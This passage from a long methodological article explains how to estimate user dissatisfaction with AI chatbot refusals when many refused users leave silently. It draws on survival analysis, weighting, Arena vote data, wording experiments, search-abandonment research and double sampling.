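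Each column adds up to 100%. Separate Kaplan–Meier estimates, each treating the other events as censoring, don't. In the example, they would give a 51% chance of getting an answer and a 70% chance of giving up. Each estimate describes a hypothetical situation in which the other event can't happen, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* notes that data can't establish what would happen there unless the events are independent, which nobody can test. Cumulative incidence requires no assumption about what would have happened to users who left if they had stayed.

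It also allows a fair comparison of refusal policies if the provider assigns them at random, because everyone assigned to a policy stays in the denominator. Comparing success rates at the second retry alone would bring back the bias of comparing only users who reply. Kireyev avoided that bias by measuring only the first follow-up message.

Simple counts of complaints can also mislead if one policy keeps people in the chat longer. Beyersmann and colleagues discuss trials of two cancer drugs, vandetanib and abiraterone, in which a larger share of treated patients had side effects. The drugs delayed disease progression, so patients took them longer and may simply have had more time to develop side effects. The hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which side effects occurred, showed no significant increase. Similarly, a friendlier wording might draw more complaints in total because people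 stay for five refusals instead of two, even if each refusal annoys fewer of them.

### Weighting the users who keep trying

Analysts can correct for recorded differences between leavers and stayers with weights, much as they would for a single reply, but they have to update the weights after every refusal. Let pᵢ(j) be the chance that user i keeps trying after refusal j, given everything the log has recorded about that user by then. Someone who makes retry t gets the weight:

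wᵢ(t) = 1 / [pᵢ(1) × pᵢ(2) × … × pᵢ(t)]

Lin and colleagues illustrate the idea with 100 hospital patients, 80 of whom go home. Each of the 20 who remain then counts as five people. In practice, researchers estimate each patient's chance of staying from a single regression on all the visits, so patients with different characteristics and histories get different weights.

The method works only if the log records whatever makes people leave. Suppose half the users in the invented example are frustrated, and the totals are the same as before. Frustrated users leave more readily. They also write more hostile messages, so only 10% of their retries succeed, compared with 40% for calm users.

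| Invented retry example | Calm users | Frustrated users |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Make a first retry | 400 | 200 |
| Get an answer | 160 | 20 |
| Make a second retry | 140 | 70 |
| Get an answer | 56 | 7 |

If everyone had kept trying, 64% of calm users and 19% of frustrated ones would have got an answer within two retries. The average is 41.5%, well below the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 51%.

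If the log recorded frustration, calm users would have weights of 1.25 at the first retry and 2.14 at the second, and frustrated users would have weights of 2.5 and 6.43. The weighted successes would then add up to the correct total of 415 out of 1,000. If the log doesn't record frustration, everyone gets a weight of 1.67 at the first retry and 3.33 at the second. The weighted successes then add up to 510, so weighting doesn't change the error.

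The tone of a user's retries might reveal frustration, but 400 of the 610 people who give up do so without retrying. Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues (2026), in *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology*, warn of a similar problem in studies of how long patients stay on a drug. Patients who respond poorly may move to another hospital and vanish from the data, and weighting can't fully correct for this if researchers didn't measure the reasons for leaving.

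The seven frustrated users who succeed on their second retry account for 45 of the 415 weighted successes, so the estimate depends heavily on a few people. Lin and colleagues limited this problem by using stabilised weights. They multiplied each weight by the chance of staying predicted without the patient's later treatments. Their weighted estimate of deaths within 30 days was 22.8%, close to the true 24.0%, although the interval ran from 14.6% to 30.2%. They had detailed records of what kept patients in hospital, including whether they were on a ventilator, while chat logs rarely contain such informative data about why people stay.

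### Varying the assumption about people who leave

Analysts can also run a tipping-point analysis here by varying the leavers' chance of success. Law and Jackson (2015), in *Time-to-event studies*, describe a method that raises or lowers the post-censoring hazard by a chosen amount, then fills in the missing event times to match. Analysts can apply the change to everyone who left or only to some of them, which is useful if they believe some departures were only interruptions.

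In the invented example, users who stayed had a 30% chance of success at each retry. The table shows what happens if the users who left had a different chance.

| Invented retry example: leavers' chance of success at each retry | Share of all users who would succeed within two retries |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24.3% |
| 15% | 38.6% |
| 22.5% | 45.0% |
| 30% | 51.0% |
| 60% | 70.5% |

Suppose a safety team considers a refusal too weak if at least 45% of people could get past it in two retries. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 51% would lead the team to strengthen the refusal. But the decision would change if the people who left had less than a 22.5% chance of getting past it at each retry, only a quarter lower than the chance for those who stayed. Frustration could easily make that much difference, so the team shouldn't rely on the estimate. *Sensitivity analysis for calibrated inverse probability-of-censoring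 weighted estimators under non-ignorable dropout* (Su, Seaman and Yiu, 2022) provides a related check for weighted estimates.

Finding some of the missing people can make a conclusion much more secure. *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial of Budesonide/Glycopyrrolate/Formoterol* compared a three-drug inhaler with a two-drug one for chronic lung disease. In the original data, the three-drug inhaler's survival advantage would have lost statistical significance if the death rate among its users had been six to seven times higher after they withdrew. Researchers then found out whether most of the missing patients were alive, leaving 30 unaccounted for. In the updated data, the rate would have had to be more than 220 times higher for the advantage to lose significance.

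### Where the log stops

A log that closes on 31 July doesn't show whether a user who was refused on 30 July came back in August. This censoring is usually harmless for a Kaplan–Meier estimate, because the closing date doesn't depend on how the user felt. It can bias the estimate if users who were refused late in the period differ from those refused earlier, for instance because the provider changed the model in July.

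The length of follow-up also limits what a study can conclude about people who don't return. *No cure for cure models* objects to statistical models that assume some patients will never relapse, because every study follows its patients for a limited time. "Did not return within 30 days" is therefore a safer description than "never returned". Similarly, *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* found no report of a completed purchase in its 67 episodes, but doesn't treat this as a purchase rate of zero, because people may have bought something after the record ended.

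Session limits make some users who retry look as if they gave up. If a product or a researcher closes a session after 30 minutes without a message, someone who spends 40 minutes looking for a document before trying again appears to have left. With a one-hour limit, the same person would be counted as retrying slowly.

New chats have the same effect in a log that stores each conversation separately. The repeated prompts in *The Garden of Forking Prompts* suggest that people who start a new chat may even be more likely to succeed than those who stay. An analyst who censored them would then assume too low a chance of success for them, whereas ignoring frustration in the invented example made the estimate too high. Linking chats with a user identifier would recover some of these retries.

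Even a complete record of one service doesn't show what users do after they move to another. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with people who had used chatbots for mental health support. One had switched to Google's Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT, and would look like a lost user in ChatGPT's log. Another accepted a refusal only later, reasoning that "it's just a machine trying to be safe". This person might have reported being dissatisfied in a survey sent immediately after the refusal but content in one sent the next day.

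### How long a silence counts as leaving

Researchers studying whether users return must decide how long to wait before counting someone as gone. Suppose 1,000 users go silent after a refusal, on dates spread evenly over a 90-day log.

| Invented example: return window | Users who return in time | Counted as having abandoned the chatbot | Refusals early enough for full follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
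| 1 day | 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 days | 160 | 84% | 89% |
| 30 days | 200 | 80% | 67% |

The first two columns of numbers show what the analyst would find with complete follow-up, and the last shows how much of the log is usable with each window. A short window counts slow returners as lost, but lengthening it excludes more of the recent refusals. A Kaplan–Meier curve of the time until return loses less data because it uses whatever follow-up the log contains for each refusal.

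The choice of window can also affect a comparison between policies. If one wording brings people back within a day and another brings back just as many but takes up to a week, a one-day window shows a difference in abandonment that a ten-day window doesn't. The best window depends on how often people need the service. Barenbrug and colleagues make this point about skin drugs, where a gap between doses that suggests a patient has stopped one treatment may be normal for a longer-acting one.

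In *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020) studied logs from a Taiwanese bank's Facebook Messenger chatbot from May to July 2017. They defined abandonment as an absence of more than 10 days, because 79.5% of returning users came back within that time. They excluded failures after 21 July because these had less than 10 days of follow-up.

As a check, they looked at people who had been away for more than 10 days before the end of June, and 94.5% of them didn't return during the rest of the log. So the 10-day rule seems reasonable for this chatbot, but it might be less suitable for a general assistant that some people use every day and others only when they have a form to fill in.

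### What the banking chatbot study shows about leaving

Li and colleagues examined 17,136 exchanges between a chatbot and 1,685 users. In 1,607 of those exchanges, the chatbot failed to understand the user or misunderstood what they wanted. These failures were not safety refusals, and the chatbot was far more limited than current AI models, so the percentages may not carry over. But the study followed users across sessions, which few studies of refusals do.

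After a failure, users reworded their message 35% of the time and changed the subject, at least temporarily, 41% of the time. In 7% of cases they took a break of 30 minutes to 10 days, and in 18% they abandoned the chatbot. Silence was much more common in Kireyev's data, perhaps partly because Messenger keeps everything in one continuing thread.

Kireyev also cites the banking study's findings that a single failure preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments and that three or fewer preceded 90%. These are percentages of the people who left, not of everyone who had a failure. The original paper also reports the chance of leaving, which was 14.9% at the first failure and 25.9% at the second in a row.

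If both sets of percentages cover the same cases, we can roughly combine them for every 1,000 users who have a first failure.

| Reconstructed from the banking study | First failure | Second failure in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Users who reach it | 1,000 | about 380 |
| Users who then leave | 149 | about 99 |
| Share of all abandonments | 45% | 30% |
| Chance of leaving | 14.9% | 25.9% |

The first failure accounts for more departures because everyone in the table experiences it, while fewer than four in ten reach a second. People who reach a second failure are considerably more likely to leave. If the bank could improve its error message at no extra cost, it could prevent the most departures by doing so at the first failure. If it offered a human agent, which is expensive, each offer would be more likely to reach someone about to leave if made at the second failure.

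The 45% seems to be a share only of departures that followed a failure, not of everyone who stopped using the chatbot. Eighteen percent of 1,607 failures is roughly 280 departures, which wouldn't include a customer who checked an exchange rate and had no further questions. Li and colleagues also didn't estimate how many of the people who left after a failure would have left after a useful answer, so the figures don't show how many departures the failures caused.

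The chance of leaving fell sharply after four failures in a row. Li and colleagues suggest that people who get that far are more willing to experiment. The less patient users have already left by then, so the chance of leaving can fall even if nobody becomes more tolerant of failure.

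## Votes and experiments in which every participant reacts

Someone who closes the window after a refusal leaves no reaction in a chat log, but might give one on a website that asks for a vote or in an experiment that asks for a rating. Researchers have studied refusals in both settings. These studies record most of the reactions that chat logs miss, but their conditions differ from ordinary use.

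### Votes on refusals in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, sends each visitor's request to two anonymous models and shows the responses side by side. The visitor can vote for either response, declare a tie or reject both, and learns the models' names only after voting. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used 49,938 of these comparisons to study how visitors vote on refusals.

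Pasch searched pairs of responses for phrases such as "I cannot" and labelled 3,500 responses from the matching pairs by hand. The labels separate ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, which cite a missing ability or missing information. A response that raised such a concern but still attempted the task counted as a disclaimer. Pasch then trained a language model on these labels and used it to sort every response. The model agreed with the hand labels in 88% of test cases. Those cases came from the same phrase search, so it may do worse on refusals with unusual wording.

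| Type of response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical ones 13%. After adjusting for the models and for the length and relevance of both responses, Pasch still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Adjusting for the models matters because part of the raw gap could come from some models both refusing more and writing worse answers.

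Logs can't show how the same person would react to both a refusal and an answer, but these votes come unusually close. Unlike an ordinary user, though, the voter can see what the refusal withheld. A voter may also find a refusal reasonable and still prefer the answer next to it, so a 4% win rate for refusals doesn't mean that 96% of people were dissatisfied.

Ties are harder to interpret. Arena has four buttons but Pasch reports only three outcomes, so "both are bad" votes presumably count as ties. A tie between two refusals could then mean that the voter accepted both or was annoyed by both. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe a public record of about 1.8 million Arena votes that keeps "both are bad" separate and flags refusals. The share of "both are bad" votes when both models refused would be closer to a dissatisfaction rate.

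Pasch also compared requests that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful with those it didn't. Only 30% of the requests that drew ethical refusals were flagged. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of the time and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for refusals of unflagged requests. Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. But the other model is also more likely to refuse a flagged request, so these refusals were probably compared with an ordinary answer less often. The larger share of ties for flagged requests (45% against 38%) fits that explanation.

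### People who never vote

Arena users don't have to vote. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, point out that its data reflect people's decisions to use the site and to vote. A visitor who receives two refusals may leave without voting, and neither their study nor Pasch's counts the people who do.

We can still work out which of Pasch's results depend on the people who didn't vote. Suppose a share v of the people who saw an ethical refusal beside an ordinary answer voted, and 4% of those voters chose the refusal. If every non-voter preferred the refusal, the total share preferring it would be 0.04v + (1 − v), which is below one half as long as v is above about 52%. The finding that most people don't prefer the refusal is therefore fairly safe.

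The contrast between ethical and technical refusals is more sensitive to missing votes because their win rates differ by only eight points. If the same share, v, voted on each, the difference would be sure to survive only if v was above about 93%. This allows for the worst case, in which non-voters favoured every ethical refusal and no technical one.

Pasch's sample also leaves out some people who voted. Arena lets visitors continue the conversation before voting, and Pasch dropped the 14% of conversations with more than one user message so that each vote would concern the first response. This removes anyone who argued with a refusal or rephrased the request. Unlike the people in studies of follow-up messages, the remaining voters would count as silent users in an ordinary log, which makes their votes more relevant to silent users. But if the type of refusal affects who writes again, the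 filter also changes which users the study compares.

Some people expect a refusal and never make the request, so it doesn't appear in the logs. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, account for this with a choice model, which infers what people value from the options they pick and in which refusals can affect both whether users make a risky request and which AI model they prefer. They find that proprietary models give better responses but refuse more, which lets weaker open-source models compete for risky requests.

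A provider that studies only the requests it receives could therefore conclude that users are becoming more accepting of refusals when dissatisfied users have stopped asking. In an invented example, a model refuses 1,000 people with borderline medical questions, and 700 are dissatisfied. If 400 of those 700 stop asking such questions, 300 of the remaining 600 people are dissatisfied. The rate falls from 70% to 50% although nobody has changed their mind. Asking every refused user for a vote wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the 400 who stopped asking are no longer being refused.

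### Experiments on the wording of refusals

In an experiment, researchers can decide who receives which refusal and collect a rating from every participant. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two such studies, one on refusals caused by technical limits and one on refusals caused by policy. Participants found brief, unexplained refusals the most frustrating and least useful, and generally appreciated refusals that diverted them to something else.

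Zheng and colleagues built on this work in their role-play experiment. Each of their 480 participants sent four chatbots two prepared requests each, one for each assigned motive. Each chatbot fully answered one request and responded to the other with one of four kinds of refusal, so every participant saw each kind once. The study therefore has 480 ratings of each kind of refusal and 1,920 of full answers. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, calculated from the published effects.

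| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Vague, general answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Adding a reason raised transparency ratings by about 1.5 points but satisfaction by only 0.8, and satisfaction stayed well below the midpoint of 4. Participants understood the decision better but still didn't get what they had asked for. Offering an alternative did no better than giving a reason, a less encouraging result than the earlier one for diverting denials.

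Zheng and colleagues wrote the vague answer to look cooperative and included no statement of refusal, so some participants may not have noticed that the chatbot was withholding anything. A refusal detector might also fail to flag such answers, so an analyst could struggle to find matching cases in a log.

The assigned motive explained almost none of the overall variation in ratings, although a refusal lowered satisfaction by 0.6 to 1.3 points more when the motive was malicious. The best predictor of satisfaction was how well the response matched expectations. But participants rated that match after reading the response, so the rating may be little more than a second measure of satisfaction. The correlation doesn't show that a provider could make refusals more acceptable by lowering expectations beforehand.

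### How often people meet a refusal

Zheng and colleagues' participants saw only four refusals, each worded differently, so the study can't show whether a good explanation becomes less effective when repeated. Nahar and colleagues tested this by showing each participant 18 questions and responses, of which none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group. Some groups saw only "I am unable to answer that question", and others also read that the system had found too little or conflicting information.

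With two refusals, explanations raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Unexplained refusals scored close to the minimum in both cases, so the study could hardly detect whether repeating them lowered satisfaction further.

Refusals didn't seem to affect how people rated the other responses. Average satisfaction was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals. Replacing two of 18 ratings of 3.38 with ratings of 1.91 gives an average of 3.22, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

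At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and the groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. So a person can dislike a refusal without thinking less of the chatbot. An analyst estimating reactions to refusals has to decide whether Y is the rating of the refusal or the rating of the chatbot, because one can't substitute for the other.

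Participants with a strong need for definite answers were an exception, rating the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. If such people are also more likely to leave after a refusal, the average rating would understate how much silent users dislike refusals.

### What people describe after a refusal

Ratings collected within seconds can't show how a reaction develops. *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal.

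The survey asked people to judge refusal scenarios on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. Together, the groups expected the long-term effect to be better than the short-term one (4.07 against 3.49). The ratings are predictions about other people's experiences, and the scenarios came mostly from news reports and Reddit posts, which over-represent bad ones.

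One case in the interviews fits the prediction. A user who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it "did the right thing". Another user, who had a disability, found suggestions such as taking a walk outside upsetting, and avoided crisis lines because of privacy concerns. Whether a referral satisfies or angers someone may depend on whether they can act on it, and the log may not show how a user who went silent felt.

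People can accept a refusal without feeling helped. One user who later accepted a refusal said, "But I still felt like nobody could help me." A survey that asked only whether the refusal was reasonable would record this person as satisfied.

Professionals generally supported sending people in crisis to human care but recognised that a refusal might feel like abandonment. One suggested someone already depressed could conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." Another compared refusals to her own decisions to report suicidal plans, which often upset her clients. She could try to repair the relationship afterwards, but doubted a chatbot could.

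*Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of 22 creative writers, also found degrees of acceptance, ranging from willingness to reflect on how they used AI to a wish to ignore the refusal or get around it with another system. Coding Y as satisfied or dissatisfied would hide these differences. Neither study can show how common each reaction is, but both help an analyst choose what to ask and which groups to keep separate.

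### Carrying experimental results over to a log

An analyst can use experimental ratings to narrow the range of possible reactions among silent users. This requires matching the refusals in the log with those in the experiment on at least four things:

- **The request.** Zheng and colleagues' neutral questions included "How do vaccines work?", which may have seemed absurd to refuse. Their ratings probably overstate dissatisfaction with refusals of plainly dangerous requests.
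- **The stated reason.** Nahar and colleagues' refusals cited a lack of information. The ethical reasons common in Li and colleagues' sample shift the blame onto the user, and Pasch's results suggest that people dislike ethical refusals more.
- **The wording.** A bare refusal in the log needs ratings of bare refusals.
- **Earlier refusals.** An explanation that helps the first time may do little the fourth time.

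The analyst then assumes that attitudes transfer. Among people who made the same kind of request and read the same kind of refusal, the share who are dissatisfied must be the same in the experiment as in ordinary use:

P(Y = 1 | X, experiment) = P(Y = 1 | X, T = 1, log)

This is an assumption about all refused users. Participants in the experiment include people who would have replied and people who would have left, so the analyst shouldn't apply the result directly to silent users. If q is the share of all refused users who are dissatisfied, the share among silent users is:

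E[Y | R = 0] = (q − r × E[Y | R = 1]) / (1 − r)

Zheng and colleagues report average satisfaction ratings, not the share of participants who were dissatisfied, but the averages set a lower limit on that share. If a rating below 4 counts as dissatisfied, everyone else gave a rating at least 3 points above the minimum of 1. Bare refusals averaged only 1.07 points above the minimum, so at most 1.07 / 3, or 36%, of participants can have given a rating of 4 or more, and at least 64% were dissatisfied. The same calculation gives at least 39% for refusals with a reason. In both cases, the share could be as high as 100%.

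If the provider in the invented example of two refusal policies believes that its users would react like these participants, the analyst keeps only the values that also lie within the log's worst-case bounds.

| Invented example, with limits from the experiment | Terse refusals | Explained refusals | Explained minus terse, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 10–90% | 30–80% | −60 to +70 |
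| Log and experiment | 64–90% | 39–80% | −51 to +16 |
| Same, but users may be up to 15 points less dissatisfied | 49–90% | 30–80% | −60 to +31 |
| Actual figures | 74% | 50% | −24 |

Under terse refusals, the second row implies that at least 68% of silent users were dissatisfied, compared with 50% of repliers. The experiment rules out most of the cases in which explanations do serious harm, but it doesn't settle which policy is better. The third row shows how much it still rules out if participants' attitudes only roughly match users' attitudes. Sampling error in the experiment would widen the ranges a little further.

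As with a language model's guesses, the analyst shouldn't count ratings from the experiment as observed reactions of silent users.

The log can sometimes show that users' attitudes differ from those of an experiment's participants. In the invented example, 30% of users who received an explained refusal replied and were dissatisfied. If an experiment had found that only 20% of participants disliked such refusals, the two results couldn't both describe the same population.

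### How participants differ from silent users

Neither Arena nor the experiments reproduce the situation of a person who needs something, receives a refusal and can walk away.

| Setting | Who wrote the request | What happens if the person leaves | What the person reacts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | The user | The reaction is missing | One response |
| Chatbot Arena | The user | The vote is missing | Two responses side by side |
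| Zheng and colleagues | The researchers, on topics the participant chose | The participant gives up payment | One response, with an assigned motive |
| Nahar and colleagues | The researchers | The participant gives up payment | A series of 18 responses |

Payment keeps people in the study who would otherwise have left, so researchers can record their reactions. Nahar and colleagues paid $2.94 for a task that typically took about 17 minutes. Participants lose nothing when the AI refuses, because they are paid whether or not they get an answer. A nurse who needs to know a drug's lethal dose before the end of a shift has more to lose, so experiments may underestimate how strongly people react when they need the answer.

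Other differences could make experiments overstate dissatisfaction. A participant who has to rate frustration from 1 to 7 may notice annoyance that an ordinary user would soon forget. Participants who can't leave or retry also can't relieve their annoyance. In both experiments, the refused questions seemed to deserve an answer, and such refusals may be more irritating than ones the user half expected. There is no reason to suppose that these errors cancel the ones that understate dissatisfaction.

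Matching on the request and wording may also leave large differences between people. Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much users would gain if a service chose the best of ten models' responses for each request. Knowing the user's tastes accounted for 69% of the total gain, and the request alone for the rest. The study covers preferences among responses in general, not reactions to refusals, but it suggests that two people with the same request can want quite different responses, and silent users may differ from participants in those tastes.

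Attitudes also change over time. In their study of Arena votes, Chen and colleagues compared votes from 2023 and 2024 on 14 pairs of unchanged models that people had judged often in both years. The share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across the wider sample, however, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. A dissatisfaction rate from an old experiment may therefore be too low for current users, even if the experiment's ranking of wordings still holds.

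Bare refusals came last in both sets of experiments on wording, so the ranking has better support than the size of the effects. On Arena, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, but Pasch couldn't randomise length, and longer technical refusals showed no clear advantage. Nahar and colleagues' result for frequent refusals suggests that the benefit of an explanation can shrink to almost nothing. An analyst could reasonably assume that explanations don't lower satisfaction on average, but would need much stronger evidence to assume that they raise it by a fixed amount.

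An experiment could test part of the transfer assumption directly. After a refusal, participants could reply, move on to another task or end the chat, all for the same payment, and everyone would then rate the refusal. Researchers would have both R and Y for every participant and could measure the gap in ratings between repliers and silent users for each wording. If participants brought their own requests, this gap would be a better starting point for δ, the assumed difference in a pattern-mixture model, than one from conversations unrelated to refusals.

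## Recording and asking what silent users did next

A provider can study silent users directly by logging what people do after a refusal and asking some of those who left what they thought of the refusal. Better logging can rule out some explanations for a user's silence, such as a lost connection, but it rarely shows whether the person was dissatisfied, so the provider usually has to ask.

### What to log after a refusal

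A log should keep every refusal, including those that end a conversation and those that come from a safety filter instead of the model. The storage format can also hide a user's reply to a refusal. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports 1,498,473 user messages in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M and exactly as many responses, because the release stores complete exchanges of one message and one response. This format keeps a refusal at the end of a conversation but would drop a user message that never got a response, so someone who wrote back during a server fault would look silent. Saving each message as it arrives avoids this problem.

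The log should also keep the original refusal when a user edits the request or regenerates the response, and record which wording the user saw. Other events help narrow down what a user's silence means.

| Event to record | What it suggests about a silent user | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the refusal, and when the user closed the chat | Whether they had time to read it | An open window doesn't mean that anyone is reading |
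| Lost connection or crash | They may have been interrupted | An annoyed user may force the app to close |
| Edited request or regenerated response | They still wanted an answer | Some people are only testing the model |
| Similar request in a new chat | They had not given up | Two people may share an account |
| Copying text from the refusal | Part of it was useful, such as a helpline number | They may be sharing it in order to complain |
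| Copying their own request | They may have taken it to another service | They may only be saving it |
| Rating | They liked or disliked the response | Few people may rate, and some rate the rule rather than the wording |
| Return within 1, 7 or 30 days | They still use the service | They may have no alternative, for example at work |

When a user copies text, the log only has to record that they did and whether the text came from the request or the refusal. The log also has to record whether the rating buttons were visible, because a missing rating is uninformative if the user couldn't give one.

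Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, list similar signs of dissatisfaction with Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, including interrupting a response, abandoning a conversation and rephrasing a request. They warn that such feedback is noisy. Several signs together are more informative than one. A user who regenerates a refusal twice, copies the request and doesn't return for 30 days has probably gone elsewhere for an answer. Someone who copies a helpline number and comes back the next day with a different question may have found the refusal useful, but could also have been upset by it.

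### Good abandonment in web search

Search companies faced a similar problem when people left a results page without clicking. The companies generally counted this as a failure, but someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast on the results page and leave satisfied. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called such cases good abandonment. They sampled Google searches after which the user neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours, and judged from each query whether an ideal results page could have met the need.

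| Share of abandoned searches that a results page could have satisfied | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These percentages are upper limits, because the researchers assumed an ideal page and included doubtful cases. When they looked at Google's actual results, the page clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of these mobile searches and 56% of the PC ones. They could not know what the users had wanted.

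A log owner could sort silent conversations in the same two steps, first asking whether any refusal could have met the user's need, then reading the refusal to see whether it did. If someone asks whether the chatbot can open a certain type of file, "no" is a complete answer. A person in crisis may need a helpline more than the information they requested. Most refused requests would probably fail the first step, because a refusal withholds what the user asked for. Good abandonment is therefore likely to be rarer after refusals than after searches.

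A user may also accept that the model was right to refuse but still leave without what they needed, a case the search definition leaves out. The log owner should therefore record separately whether the user accepted the refusal and whether their need was met.

Later researchers tried to detect good abandonment from behaviour. For *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues asked 60 people to look up facts on a phone and rate their satisfaction. They also paid judges to assess a larger set of real searches. Their program used swipes, estimated reading times and other signals to separate good abandonment from bad with 75% accuracy.

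The individual signals were weak. The total distance a user swiped correlated with satisfaction at only −0.10 and −0.14 in the two datasets, and time spent on the results page did not correlate significantly in either. Time spent looking at a refusal may be just as uninformative, because a slow reader and an angry one can both keep the window open. Outside judges aren't a dependable substitute for asking users, either. The first two judges agreed on only 73% of cases, even though they had the query, a screenshot and the neighbouring searches.

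*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they had left, both at the moment of leaving and in a later survey, and found that one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction. Sorting every silent user into satisfied or dissatisfied would misclassify such people, so the categories need to include "interrupted" and "unknown".

### Who never gets asked

After some responses, Amazon had Alexa ask users a question such as "Did I answer your question?" Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, acknowledge that the answers were biased towards the positive. Alexa could not ask people who interrupted it or ended the exchange early, and these people were often dissatisfied.

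The bias also made the answers look easier to predict than they were. Trained annotators agreed with users' yes-or-no answers 97.4% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.79, where 1 is perfect. These figures imply that about 93% of the answers were positive, so an annotator who always guessed "satisfied" would have matched users' answers nearly as often.

Many users ignored the question, and the researchers found that most of these silences followed a satisfying experience. That result probably doesn't apply to refusals. The researchers classed interruptions and requests that Alexa couldn't handle as ineligible for feedback. The unhandled requests, including those where Alexa replied "I'm sorry" or said nothing, are the cases most like a refusal. Amazon relied on annotators to cover them, but the annotators couldn't fully tell what the user had wanted.

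A chat provider would repeat this mistake if it showed rating buttons only after completed answers, or only once a user had sent a second message. Even with buttons on every refusal, the provider would get no ratings from people who close the window immediately, so it has to contact some of them later.

### Asking a random sample of silent users

In double sampling, researchers collect whatever data they can get easily, then try hard to reach a random sample of the people whose data are missing. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) traces its use against survey nonresponse to a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz, who proposed interviewing some of the people who hadn't returned a postal questionnaire. *Double Sampling for Informatively Missing Data* applies the method to medical records when data are missing not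 at random. For refusals, the provider would start with the log and then survey a random sample of silent users.

The estimate uses the same weighted average as the bias formula, with the survey filling in the unknown term:

E[Y] = r × (share of repliers dissatisfied) + (1 − r) × (share of surveyed silent users dissatisfied)

Suppose the provider in the invented example of two refusal policies gets answers from 400 randomly chosen silent users in the terse group, and 80% of them are dissatisfied. The estimated dissatisfaction rate for the whole group is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 74%, which matches the true rate. Nearly all the sampling error comes from the 400 answers, so the standard error is about 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 1.6 percentage points.

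If another 400 answers from silent users in the explained group show 40% dissatisfaction, the estimate for that group is 50%, and the difference between the policies is −24 points, give or take about 4. With these 800 answers, the provider could correct the wrong ranking it got from 7,000 replies. It doesn't have to model why silent users left or assume that they resemble repliers.

The weights are essential because if the analyst combined the 400 answers with the 2,000 terse replies without them, silent users would make up a sixth of the data instead of four-fifths, and 1,320 of 2,400 people, or 55%, would be counted as dissatisfied.

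Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues (2008), in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts*, show how much this can matter. They studied 8,977 adults at two HIV clinics in Kenya, 3,624 of whom had dropped out. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of the dropouts and found out whether 621 of them were alive. Based only on deaths the clinics already knew about, the estimated share of patients who died within a year of enrolling was 1.7%. It rose to 2.8% when the newly discovered deaths were added without weights, and to between 9% and 10% when the traced patients were weighted to represent all dropouts. The weighted estimate is also uncertain, because the workers gave priority to patients who had recently started treatment and located only 54% of those they looked for.

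### When some people don't answer the survey

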